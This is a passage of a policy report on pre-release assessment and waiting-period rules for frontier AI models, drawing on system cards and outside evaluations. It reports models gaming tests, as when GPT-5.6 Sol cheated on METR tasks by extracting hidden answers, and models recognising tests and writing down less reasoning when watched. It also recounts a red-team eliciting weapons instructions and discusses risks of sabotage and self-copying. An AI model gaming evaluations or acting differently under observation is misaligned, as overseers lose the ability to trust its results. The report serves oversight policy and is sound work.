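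Even a perfectly comparable figure would show only that a model had reached a threshold, not that the safeguards were sufficient. That takes a separate judgement, which makes this an approval rule. The statement concedes that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but doesn't say who would make it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported that Pachocki had called on 22 November for developers to agree on the monitoring improvements needed at each threshold, so OpenAI may have an agreement between companies in mind. Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduced. For now, the proposal is best read as support for approval rules in general.

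Amodei (2026) is clearer about who should decide. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* outlines federal legislation that would include mandatory testing and a waiting period before new models may help build their successors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that government agencies or licensed outside organisations would run the tests, and that regulators could block a commercial release, or internal training and deployment, if they found the risks unacceptable. This is a full approval rule, because someone outside the company holds a veto. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports the plan but asks who would decide what a risk assessment must contain and whether it is good enough. The same question applies to every hold in this section, and only Amodei's and Third Way's proposals give the decision to someone outside the industry.

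### A hold with no end date

The main drawback of a completion rule is that nobody knows when the hold will end. Customers can't plan, and the developer may lose ground to rivals. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model "substantial", because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. OpenAI complained of a "real competitive cost" when it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September. Both companies chose their delays and could end them, which a developer waiting for an outside assessor can't do.

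The length of the hold depends on the assessor's workload as well as on the model. Suppose one team assesses all frontier models and takes 45 days over each, so it can finish about eight a year. If developers submit ten, about two are waiting at the end of the year, and the next developer to submit waits nearly three months for its assessment to start. The queue grows by about two models every year. A second team would clear it, so a small shortage of staff can delay a release by more than the assessment itself does. Ten models a year may also be too low, since Freedom Bunker counted four from Google alone between mid-October and 18 November 2026.

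US chemical regulation is a test of what happens when a legislature accepts this drawback. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company had to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before starting to make a new chemical. If the agency took no action in that time, the company could go ahead. In this report's terms, the law set a review window whose default was release.

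Congress changed the default in June 2016. A company now can't begin producing a new chemical until the EPA has made a finding on its risks. If the agency finds that the chemical may pose an unreasonable risk, or that it has too little information to judge, it must impose restrictions. The law still gives the agency 90 days, which it can extend to 180. But if the agency misses the deadline, it must refund the company's fee and still make a finding, and the chemical stays off the market until it does. The new rule combines a completion requirement for the agency with an approval requirement for the company.

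The refund was evidently not enough to keep the EPA on time. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in January 2023 that the EPA had missed most of its deadlines for reviewing chemicals since the change, and partly blamed gaps in its workforce planning.

Not all of this delay should be counted against the new rule. Before 2016, a chemical could go on the market after 90 days whether the agency had no concerns or had simply run out of time. Under the new rule, an unfinished review shows up as a delay. But we can't tell from missed deadlines how many harmful chemicals the longer reviews caught, and a defender of the change would need to show that. Delays might also do more damage in AI, because a company can sell a useful chemical for decades, while a frontier model held back for six months may reach the market behind its competitors.

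### Who would do the assessing

The obvious federal assessor for AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, which evaluates models that developers submit voluntarily. In his August 2026 memo, Sexton argues that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small for it to assess models reliably and systematically. He wants Congress to give it at least $100 million a year and make vetting mandatory. Independent evaluators would have to determine whether a model is safe to release, and developers could not publicly release one that failed.

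Sexton proposes an approval rule, which would add to CAISI's work by requiring it to assess every covered model, including those that developers now keep to themselves, and to defend its refusals. He acknowledges the risk of delay, noting that developers release models every few months while agencies such as the FDA can take years to act. To address this, he proposes that decisions to block or release a model be "time-bound and reversible". He doesn't give a number of days or explain what would happen to a blocked model when the time ran out, a choice Congress had to make for chemicals.

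Sexton's alternative is to license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, which developers would pay. This would save public money, and private firms might find it easier to hire when demand rises. But an auditor paid by developers has a reason to go easy on them, and he warns that badly designed auditors could become rubber stamps. Private auditors would also find it harder than a government agency to get classified information.

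The FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, uses such auditors. An auditor that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. As Sexton objects, the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked. The Secretary's emergency power works only if someone finds the danger in time, and a model could still go on sale before any auditor has finished examining it.

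## How a completion rule can be met by a shallow assessment

Under a completion rule, a developer can release a model sooner by finishing the assessment early. It can do this by hiring more testers or by asking the assessors to do less, and the assessment counts as complete in both cases.

### Why finishing early pays

The leading US developers are so close that a few weeks can decide whether a new model is the best on the market. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each extra day of testing costs a developer $2 million in lost sales and has a 1 per cent chance of revealing a serious fault, which the developer would then repair. If the model went on sale with the fault, the developer would lose $100 million and other people would lose $900 million. Another day of testing saves the developer $1 million on average, half of what it costs, so the developer stops testing. But when other people's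 losses are included, the same day saves $10 million on average, five times what it costs.

The developer in this example isn't reckless, but it counts only its own losses. Competition makes each day of delay more expensive for the developer without making the fault any less harmful to others. Legal liability and reputation counteract this by shifting part of the $900 million onto the developer. Standards can also slip across the industry. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers' policies measure risk relative to competitors, so once one company shortens its tests, the others can cite that to justify shortening theirs.

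Most of the evidence on how assessments vary comes from developers' own system cards, which can be quite candid. The cases below show how much the results depend on choices that a rule requiring only completion leaves to the developer. They don't show that anyone cut a test short to save time.

### Narrower questions and weaker effort

An assessment goes faster if it covers less. For GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, OpenAI prioritised reusing attack prompts from red-teaming earlier models over having people attack the new one. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-4.5 System Card* that these prompts were still informative because models still did badly on them. GPT-4.5 avoided an unsafe answer on 51 per cent of the first set. The older o3-mini did so on 26 per cent, which OpenAI said it expected because the prompts came from attacks on o3-mini alone. By the same reasoning, GPT-4.5 would probably have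 scored below 51 per cent on attacks designed for it.

Scope also includes the setting in which testers use the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a small pilot in which an automated tester gave the model a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs. The tester got the model to enter detailed instructions for making mustard gas into a spreadsheet. Some kinds of misuse in the pilot were absent or much rarer in text conversations. Opus 4.5, which had been on the market since the previous November, gave similar results. A developer that tested only text conversations could truthfully report that its misuse assessment was complete without knowing about these problems.

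Weak elicitation is harder to spot. Elicitation is the effort to draw out everything a model can do, for example with better instructions, more computing time or a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools and organises its work). *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that company policies commonly state an intention to test in a way that doesn't underestimate the model. But a test with weak elicitation produces a score that looks like any other, so a reader of the report can't tell what better elicitation would have found.

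A model's score can depend heavily on how assessors test it. On one automated test of AI research skills, an experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's score compared with Anthropic's standard scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, the model scored 65.4 per cent at its maximum effort setting and 55.1 per cent at its lowest, where it also produced 40 per cent less text. Other methods make little difference. Telling the model to use tools heavily and start by writing its own tests raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, from 80.8 to 81.4 per cent. Assessors can't know how much an overlooked method would matter until they try it, and each attempt takes time.

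OpenAI called its dangerous-capability results for GPT-4.5 a lower bound, which further training, longer runs or different scaffolds might exceed. A lower bound can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a rule requires extra safeguards above a certain score, a developer can stay below that score by not building a better scaffold.

### Fewer runs

Running fewer tests makes assessors less likely to find a dangerous failure. Suppose a model fails dangerously with probability p each time someone gives it a certain kind of task. The chance that n independent runs all go well is (1 − p)^n, so assessors see at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 0.1 per cent, 100 runs reveal the failure 9.5 per cent of the time and 3,000 runs reveal it 95 per cent of the time. A team that does 100 runs and a team that does 3,000 can both report that they completed the test,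 but the first team will usually find no failures.

A clean result also gives an upper bound on p. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5 per cent chance, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small, taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n. After 100 clean runs the failure rate could still be 3 per cent, and after 3,000 it could be 0.1 per cent. If users give the model a million such tasks a day, it could fail up to 30,000 times a day in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

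These figures hold only if the runs resemble real use and the assessors recognise every failure. If they recognise only half of the failures, the chance of detecting a fault that occurs in 0.1 per cent of runs falls from 95 to 78 per cent over 3,000 runs.

How much time a developer saves by doing fewer runs depends on whether people read the results. Computers can do 3,000 automated runs in parallel, so cutting them to 100 may save only hours. If a person needs ten minutes to read each transcript, 100 transcripts take about 17 hours and 3,000 take 500 hours, or twelve and a half working weeks. A developer in a hurry therefore saves the most time by cutting careful human reading.

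OpenAI reported in its GPT-5 system card that a model called ChatGPT agent had earlier failed all 16 tries at an exercise in gaining higher privileges on a computer, but succeeded once when retested with 30 tries. OpenAI attributed the better result to the larger number of tries. If the true success rate is 1 in 30, a test with 16 tries will record no successes 58 per cent of the time. The exercise was fairly easy, so the result mattered little, but the same arithmetic applies to harder exercises.

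The way uncertainty is reported can hide this problem. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI calculated confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its recorded attempts, and warned that the intervals can be too narrow when there are few attempts and the success rate is near zero. If every attempt fails, every resample contains only failures, and the interval runs from zero to zero. An exact calculation for 16 failed attempts gives an upper bound of 17 per cent on the success rate.

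Human red-teaming has the same limits, except that they depend on the hours spent testing rather than the number of runs. Nineteen specialists with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours over ten days looking for ways round GPT-5's restrictions on weapons information. They reported 46 ways, but OpenAI judged that only three gave practically useful help, and said that its monitoring system would have blocked all three. At that rate of one such finding per 127 hours, a tester working a 40-hour week would have about a 73 per cent chance of finding none.

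### Late access and early checkpoints

Even if a developer doesn't cut its own tests, it can learn less by bringing in outside evaluators late. METR had seven days of access to an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for its evaluation. METR has written that this access began a week before release, so a serious finding at the end of the week would have come at about the time of the launch. OpenAI described METR's tests as "quick experiments", run in a scaffold optimised for another OpenAI model, o1.

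METR's evaluation of GPT-5 later that year took three weeks, and OpenAI supplied all the key background information METR requested. Even so, METR pointed out that if it had found significant risks, the best time to act on them would already have passed. The dangers it was assessing, such as a model sabotaging research or copying itself without permission, can arise while the developer is still using the model internally.

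The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, spent three working days testing an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.6 for sabotage of AI safety research. It found none, but acknowledged in the summary Anthropic published that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios and had not tested for other risks. The figure for Opus 4.5 is eight days, but it is less reliable. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's list, which was partly compiled by an AI model, attributes it to Anthropic's system card.

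Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, received two checkpoints of Opus 4.6, on 24 and 26 January 2026. Anthropic released the model in early February. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model often remarked that it was being tested, and models may behave differently when tested. Apollo concluded that it would learn little without substantial new experiments, which would take a long time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment. In the summary it wrote with Anthropic, it asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

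Outside testing has continued for models released since June 2026. METR (2026) tested the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, presumably one without the usual safeguards. METR listed what OpenAI had provided but didn't say for how long. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July, includes UK AISI's tests of the model on a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks.

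| Model | Outside assessor | Version tested | Documented time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | Earlier checkpoint | 7 days of access | OpenAI |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | Pre-release model | 3 weeks of work | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | Pre-release model | 8 days of testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | Early snapshot | 3 working days of testing | Anthropic |
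| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Apollo Research | Two checkpoints | First access on 24 January; no formal assessment | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Not stated in METR's report | METR |

All the stated durations are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice lists as appropriate for most evaluations. But they may not be typical, because developers often don't disclose how long outside testers had access, and the undisclosed periods could be longer or shorter. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that the longest continuous access at one developer with nine outside testing groups was between two and three weeks. The durations also measure different things. As miclchen points out, getting access seven days before a launch doesn't mean spending seven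 days on evaluation.

Short access does not prove poor work either. UK AISI compared Opus 4.6 with two earlier Claude models, and an assessor with tests ready can do more in three days than one that has to invent them. Good information can also compensate for limited time. METR had much more confidence in its conclusions about GPT-5 than in those of its previous pre-release evaluations because OpenAI gave it background information. Still, the blogger thezvi argued in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a few days is too little for outside testers, though he thought he would probably have accepted the model's release after proper tests. Apollo's refusal is stronger evidence for his view than the number of days, because Apollo itself said it needed more time.

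Outside testers with early access usually get an early checkpoint, and the results can depend on which one. When Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6, some did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomous work. Anthropic counted the highest score any snapshot reached, which is a good precaution. A developer that wanted a reassuring report could instead pick a weak snapshot, and the assessment would be just as complete. Outsiders could reasonably start on an early version and repeat the most important tests on the final one. UK AISI partly did this by confirming that its conclusions also appeared to fit the final version of Opus 4.6.

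### Assessors who depend on the developer

A developer that chooses its own assessor can choose one that will accept a small job. Even an honest assessor can face pressure to accept, because companies give outsiders access to unreleased models voluntarily. One interviewee in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said "you have to stay on their good side". An assessor that regularly asks for another month may not get access to the next model.

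METR has tried to limit this dependence. According to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies provide access and free use of their models. But it still relies on developers for facts. METR acknowledged that many of the checks in its report on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, rested on specific assurances from the company.

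METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. The two sides informally understood that this review would look only for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, although it supports such arrangements as a way to develop better methods.

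Developers' internal checks do little to fill the gap. Seven of the twelve companies in the study by Stelling and colleagues scored zero on involving internal auditors. Time pressure can also make a developer rely on the model it is testing. Anthropic used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software used to evaluate the model and to analyse the results. The company didn't think this created a significant risk, but it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

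### How to make "completed" mean more

A legislature could specify in the rule what the assessment must include. For example, it could require about 3,000 runs, which would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in 1,000 tries, and require the developer to repeat key tests on the version it releases. Anyone with the records could check whether the developer had met both requirements. This approach would work well against too few runs and unrepresentative checkpoints, but less well against weak elicitation, because nobody can specify in advance the best way to draw out the abilities of a model that doesn't exist yet.

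Tests named in a rule also go out of date. Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and Anthropic concluded that its current cyber benchmarks could no longer track progress. If a statute had named Cybench, developers would still have to run it, even though they would learn almost nothing from the results.

Even a good test can be completed without producing a reliable result. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated on the tasks, for instance by extracting hidden answers. Its time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust and relied partly on OpenAI's other test results and the general trend to judge the model. A rule that required only a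 time-horizon test would still have been met. This is another reason to define an assessment by the questions it has to answer, and to have someone judge when they are settled.

Independent assessors are better placed to make that judgement, but only if they don't need the developer's goodwill. The rule would have to give them a right of access and let someone other than the developer choose them. It could let developers remove trade secrets from a report, which METR thinks reasonable, but not block conclusions about risk. Assessors would also need a right to background information, because an independent team that knows nothing about how a model was trained may learn less than a fully briefed team that is friendly to the developer.

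The easiest remedy is to require assessors to publish the limits of their work. If a report gives the number of runs, the checkpoint, the scaffold and the dates of access, readers can calculate for themselves how much the results show, as they can with ChatGPT agent's 16 tries. UK AISI and Apollo have stated such limits in a paragraph or two. But publication alone does not hold back a release. Apollo's statement that its work should not count as evidence appeared in the system card for a model that Anthropic was already releasing.

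If the assessor had a right to refuse sign-off, the assessment would be complete only when the assessor certified that it had enough time, access and information to answer the questions in the rule. This right would not be a power to approve the model, since an assessor could sign a report that finds the model dangerous. Financial auditors can similarly decline to give an opinion on a company's accounts when they can't get enough evidence.

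Both developers and assessors could abuse the right to refuse to sign. A developer could switch to a more lenient assessor, so the rule should make refusals public and require any replacement to address the first assessor's objections. An assessor, which loses nothing by a delay, could ask for research that might take years, so the rule should require it to list the missing work when it refuses and to sign once that work is done. With these limits, the right to refuse seems the strongest of the four remedies, because a thin assessment would then delay the release instead of speeding it up. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had good reason to send Apollo a checkpoint well before 24 January.

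## What a waiting period guarantees

If a developer obeys a waiting period of D days, at least D days pass between the clock start and the release. Finishing the assessment early by hiring more testers or running tests in parallel doesn't shorten this interval, and neither does reporting better results. Outsiders who know the start date can rely on the interval even if they trust neither the developer nor its assessors.

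A waiting period that ends on day D delays a developer only if the developer would otherwise have released its model on an earlier day R, and the delay is D − R days. The rule therefore affects only fast developers, including those that are fast because they are good at testing.

The rule guarantees a waiting period, but not that anyone will use it well or at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that companies must make "wise use of the time we gain". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists the uses he had in mind: more reliable day-to-day operations, alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and better testing. Software makers, outside evaluators and critics could also use the time, but they all need more than time.

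### Tests that nobody can hurry

Assessors can speed up much of their work by adding people or computers, but some steps must be done in sequence. A trial of whether a model helps beginners with laboratory biology, for example, takes at least as long as the laboratory work. If an assessment has S days of sequential steps and W person-days of work that people can share, n assessors need S + W/n days. If S is 20 and W is 200, ten people finish in 40 days and a hundred in 22, but no team can finish in fewer than 20.

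Inventing a new test can also take time, even with extra computers. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, reports that about half the time, GPT-6 Astra recognised that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Someone has to design tests that the model doesn't recognise, since running the same tests more often won't solve this, and the first attempts may fail.

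A completion rule that lists a slow test already guarantees time for it, because the developer can't finish the assessment until the test is over. A waiting period helps only with slow tests that the rule doesn't list and faults that appear in ordinary use. If a company's staff encounter a serious fault at random, once every 30 days on average, the chance that they encounter it within t days is 1 − e^(−t/30), which is 37 per cent for 14 days, 63 per cent for 30 and 95 per cent for 90. This requires staff to use the model during the wait, so a rule that also blocked all internal use would prevent them from finding faults this way.

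### A head start for defenders

Software makers can use a delay to repair flaws before attackers get hold of a model that can find them. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview gave some of them that time. Mozilla reported 271 fixes to its Firefox browser from work with the model. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the Tech Trenches blog, Amodei later wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June.

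Mozilla could make those fixes because it had access to the model. If Anthropic had withheld Mythos from everyone for four months and then released it to everyone, defenders and attackers would have started on the same day. Anthropic instead used staged access, in which some outsiders get a model before others. A waiting period that blocked every release, even to partners, would have prevented this, so a rule meant to give defenders a head start has to let them use the model while everyone else waits. Anthropic also didn't fix an end date in advance, so the case supports giving defenders time but not any particular number of days.

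Defenders need staff as well as access. A software maker that learns of 300 flaws on day 0 and can repair five a day will still have 150 unrepaired flaws when a 30-day wait ends. Its customers then have to install the repairs, and attackers can study a published repair to find the flaw it fixes. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed*, an opinion piece, cites an industry tracker of the average time between a flaw's disclosure and the first observed attack using it. That time fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. If these figures are right, customers who take a week to install a repair are exposed for most of that week, so defenders gain most from the time before anyone discloses the flaw.

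A head start also ends when attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. According to *Our latest work*, the research organisation Epoch AI found in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four months behind the best closed ones. If that gap persists and no rule covers open models, holding back a closed model for much longer than four months would do little for defenders. Restricted access can fail sooner. Tech Trenches writes that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

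### Time for outsiders to look

Outside scrutiny can take longer than many of the waiting periods in current proposals. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to study how much AI was speeding up the company's own research, and published its findings on 5 November, 85 days after it started. A 90-day wait would just have covered this work, but a 30-day wait would have ended about a third of the way through. However, METR was studying a whole company, and its evaluation of a single model, GPT-5, took only three weeks.

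A waiting period helps outside evaluators only if they get access early in it. With access to GPT-4.5 from day 0 of a 30-day wait, METR would have had more than four weeks to test it instead of one. If it had found a serious problem in the first week, OpenAI would have had three weeks to respond. If a developer hands over the model on day 23, evaluators still get only one week. Amodei wants independent evaluators with employee-like access to work inside each company, which would let them see the model before the waiting period starts. thezvi supports the idea but thinks companies have so far granted less access than they promised.

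Critics without access to the model need published information about it. Developers usually publish a system card when they release a model, so a waiting period does little for public scrutiny unless the rule makes them publish the card when the period starts. Critics also need to persuade someone with the power to postpone the release, because the waiting period will end on schedule whatever they find.

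### Less reward for rushing

The developer in the earlier example stopped testing because each extra day cost it $2 million in lost sales and saved it only $1 million on average. During a waiting period it can't sell the model, so testing doesn't cost it any sales. If the testers cost $200,000 a day, each extra day of testing saves the developer a net $800,000 on average, which gives it a reason to continue until the wait is over. After that, testing delays sales again, so the developer stops, even though other people would still benefit from more testing.

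The developer in this example keeps testing because a fault would cost it $100 million. If it expected to lose nothing from a fault, it would have no reason to pay the testers even for one day and would just wait out the period. A waiting period removes the cost of delay as a reason not to test, but the developer still needs a reason to test, which has to come from liability, reputation or conscience.

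### A speed limit on models that build models

A waiting period can restrict a developer's own use of a model instead of its release. Amodei proposed such a rule on 30 November 2026, in the second of his essays, to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then do the same. He called doing this with no human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised". He thinks today's models can't do it but may be able to soon.

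Amodei suggests five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and "pacing the frontier". The last would let authorities block the training or deployment of a model whose safety and security fell short of what its capabilities required. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese summary of the essay, reports that the speed limit would make a developer wait about 60 to 90 days before using a substantially more capable frontier model to improve the next generation's capabilities, and that the responsible agency could extend the wait. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the speed limit to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait would slow the self-improvement loop and give people time to study a model before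 it helps to build its successor.

Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Alignment, security and safety research is exempt once Anthropic confirms the model is safe to use internally. Amodei calls the rule an experiment, and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says* reports that the company may add days over time.

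Anthropic has postponed pre-training its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Global News reports that the delay helped the company move staff to security work and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. That count is little evidence of how serious the issues were, but it suggests that a developer can use a delay productively.

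| Measure | What the developer may not do | Length | What ends it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amodei's proposed speed limit | Use a substantially more capable model to improve the next generation | 60 to 90 days | The end of the period, unless an agency extends it |
| Anthropic's trial | Use a model that advances the frontier to make future models more capable | 14 days after training | The end of the period |
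| Anthropic's training delay | Start pre-training its next model | At least six weeks | Anthropic's judgement that it has made enough progress |

These measures block internal use and training but not public release, so a developer could obey the speed limit and still sell a new model to everyone on the day it finished training, if no other rule prevented it. A waiting period for release would not slow self-improvement either. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them.

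If each model helps build the next, and must wait w days before starting that work, the loop can repeat at most 365/w times a year. That is four times with a 90-day wait, six with a 60-day wait and 26 with Anthropic's 14-day wait. Developers currently release new frontier models every few months, so the 14-day limit would matter only if development became several times faster.

Even below the ceiling, the wait slows progress. Let s be the speed of research with the new model, relative to its speed with the old one. Researchers who wait w days for the new model keep using the old one and lose w(s − 1) days of progress, measured at the old speed. In a 90-day wait, they lose 18 days if s is 1.2 and 360 days if s is 5. So a fixed wait slows research slightly while each new model adds little, and much more if new models start to do most of the research. This is the best argument for Amodei's speed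 limit, because nobody has to predict when self-improvement will take off.

Nobody knows the present value of s. METR estimated that capability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that the company's use of AI probably accounted for around 80 per cent of the speed-up. Tech Trenches, which reports these figures, adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The estimate covers the effect of AI as a whole, and the gain from replacing one model with the next is presumably smaller.

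A regulator could instead limit the growth of capability directly. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) describes a paper in which Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and others propose such limits, among other measures. This would address the danger more precisely than a wait, but the regulator would need a measure of capability that all developers calculate in the same way. To impose a wait, it would only need to define which models and research the rule covers, though "research" could be hard to define.

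The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a much longer delay, putting off superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Semafor's *View* describes the plan as a joint pause in frontier development by the United States and China, lasting a couple of years while the industry made it safer. Amodei's wait would recur with each new model and let research continue with older ones, and one country could adopt it alone. The AI Futures plan would give safety researchers far more time, but it depends on an agreement between rival governments that Semafor's columnist compares to a fairy tale. Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

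### Costs and objections

Developers worry most about losing ground to rivals. In the summer of 2022, Anthropic finished training the first Claude and held it back for more safety testing. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and that the race Amodei had hoped not to start began anyway. Amodei later wrote that by holding back Mythos, the company had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Rodriguez argues that this is why no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them agree that a slowdown would be safer.

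In both cases Anthropic waited alone. If a law made every frontier developer wait 60 days before release, two developers that started waiting 20 days apart could still release their models 20 days apart. Under a completion rule, a developer with slow assessors can fall behind a rival that started later. Among developers under the same law, then, this objection is stronger against completion rules than against waiting periods.

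A US law would not bind developers in China, however. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If so, a 90-day wait before release would shorten their lead in publicly available products by a quarter to a half. This loss would occur only once, because every later release would be delayed by the same 90 days, and research inside US companies could continue. A limit on internal use shortens the research lead, and shortens it further with each generation of models.

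thezvi agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to slow Chinese developers, such as tighter control of chips, and enough of an advantage to afford reasonable precautions. This is plausible for a wait that costs researchers 18 days per generation and much less so for one that costs them 360. A completion rule raises the same problem, but its cost is harder to predict.

Delay also postpones whatever good a new model would do. Rodriguez replies that people could go on using today's models, which are far from fully used, and Semafor's columnist thinks that current capabilities could support years of innovation and growth. They are probably right about the economy as a whole, but that doesn't help a patient or a software maker who needs something only the new model can do. The postponed benefits are a stronger objection to waiting periods than to completion rules. A completion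 rule holds a harmless model only while someone is still assessing it, whereas a 30-day wait holds model A for 18 days after a clean result.

Other critics suspect the motives of the companies that ask for rules. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping regulation to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, made a similar objection to the November essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that regulation would let laboratories with large legal teams write the rules and shut others out, and that Amodei had no plan for keeping the regulators in check. Tech Trenches points out that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress gave the government much narrower powers to stop a model than the essay recommends.

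Amodei would apply the law only to companies at or near the frontier, so most small firms would be exempt. Incumbents also have less opportunity to shape a waiting period than a completion rule, because nobody has to write a list of tests that might suit their existing staff and software. The agency's power to extend the wait is more open to abuse, since officials could use it against one company and not another. Waiting is harder on newcomers, because a company with only one model has to pay its staff through a 90-day hold without any sales, while a company with older models on sale keeps earning.

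Fist, Khan and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, try to meet several of these objections at once in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They want any intervention to avoid systematically disadvantaging cautious laboratories and countries or concentrating power in a few companies. They aren't certain that slowing down is worthwhile. If it becomes necessary, they would first define when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and past that point give companies incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes further automation safer. Companies would keep working under this plan, but someone would have to recognise when that point had been reached, which a routine waiting period doesn't require.

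Some critics object that Amodei's proposal is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts thought it would fail to stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar called for a ban on AI "too powerful for humans to control". The objection is correct about a waiting period on its own, because the rule only postpones a dangerous use of a model, just as a pure completion rule permits a release after a bad result. Under Amodei's proposal, authorities would need to use separate powers to block a model that is still dangerous on day 90.

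## How a waiting period can pass without adding safety

A developer can comply with a waiting period without learning anything more about its model. The simplest case is idle waiting, in which the developer gives its testers other work and releases the model when the period ends. A rule that counts only days allows this because it does not require any testing during the wait.

A waiting period can also overlap with time the developer needed anyway. According to miclchen, METR got access to GPT-5 on 10 July 2025, four weeks before its release on 7 August. If a waiting period had started when METR got access, a 14-day wait would have neither delayed the release nor given testers more time. A 30-day wait would have delayed the release by two days, and a 90-day wait would have moved it to 8 October. Overlap isn't a defect in itself, since METR spent three of those four weeks on its evaluation,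 and even a short wait stops a less careful rival from releasing a model within days.

Outsiders usually can't measure how much a waiting period delays a developer, because only the developer knows when it would otherwise have gone ahead. The blog Tech Trenches makes this complaint about Anthropic's training delay, since nobody outside the company saw the original November date. Its author still believes Anthropic postponed something, because the company also disclosed the delay in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

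### Waiting on the wrong model

Suppose a developer starts a 30-day waiting period with an early checkpoint. Testers examine that checkpoint for four weeks while the developer continues training, and on day 30 the developer releases a version that is two days old. The developer has waited 30 days, but testers have had at most two days to examine the released model.

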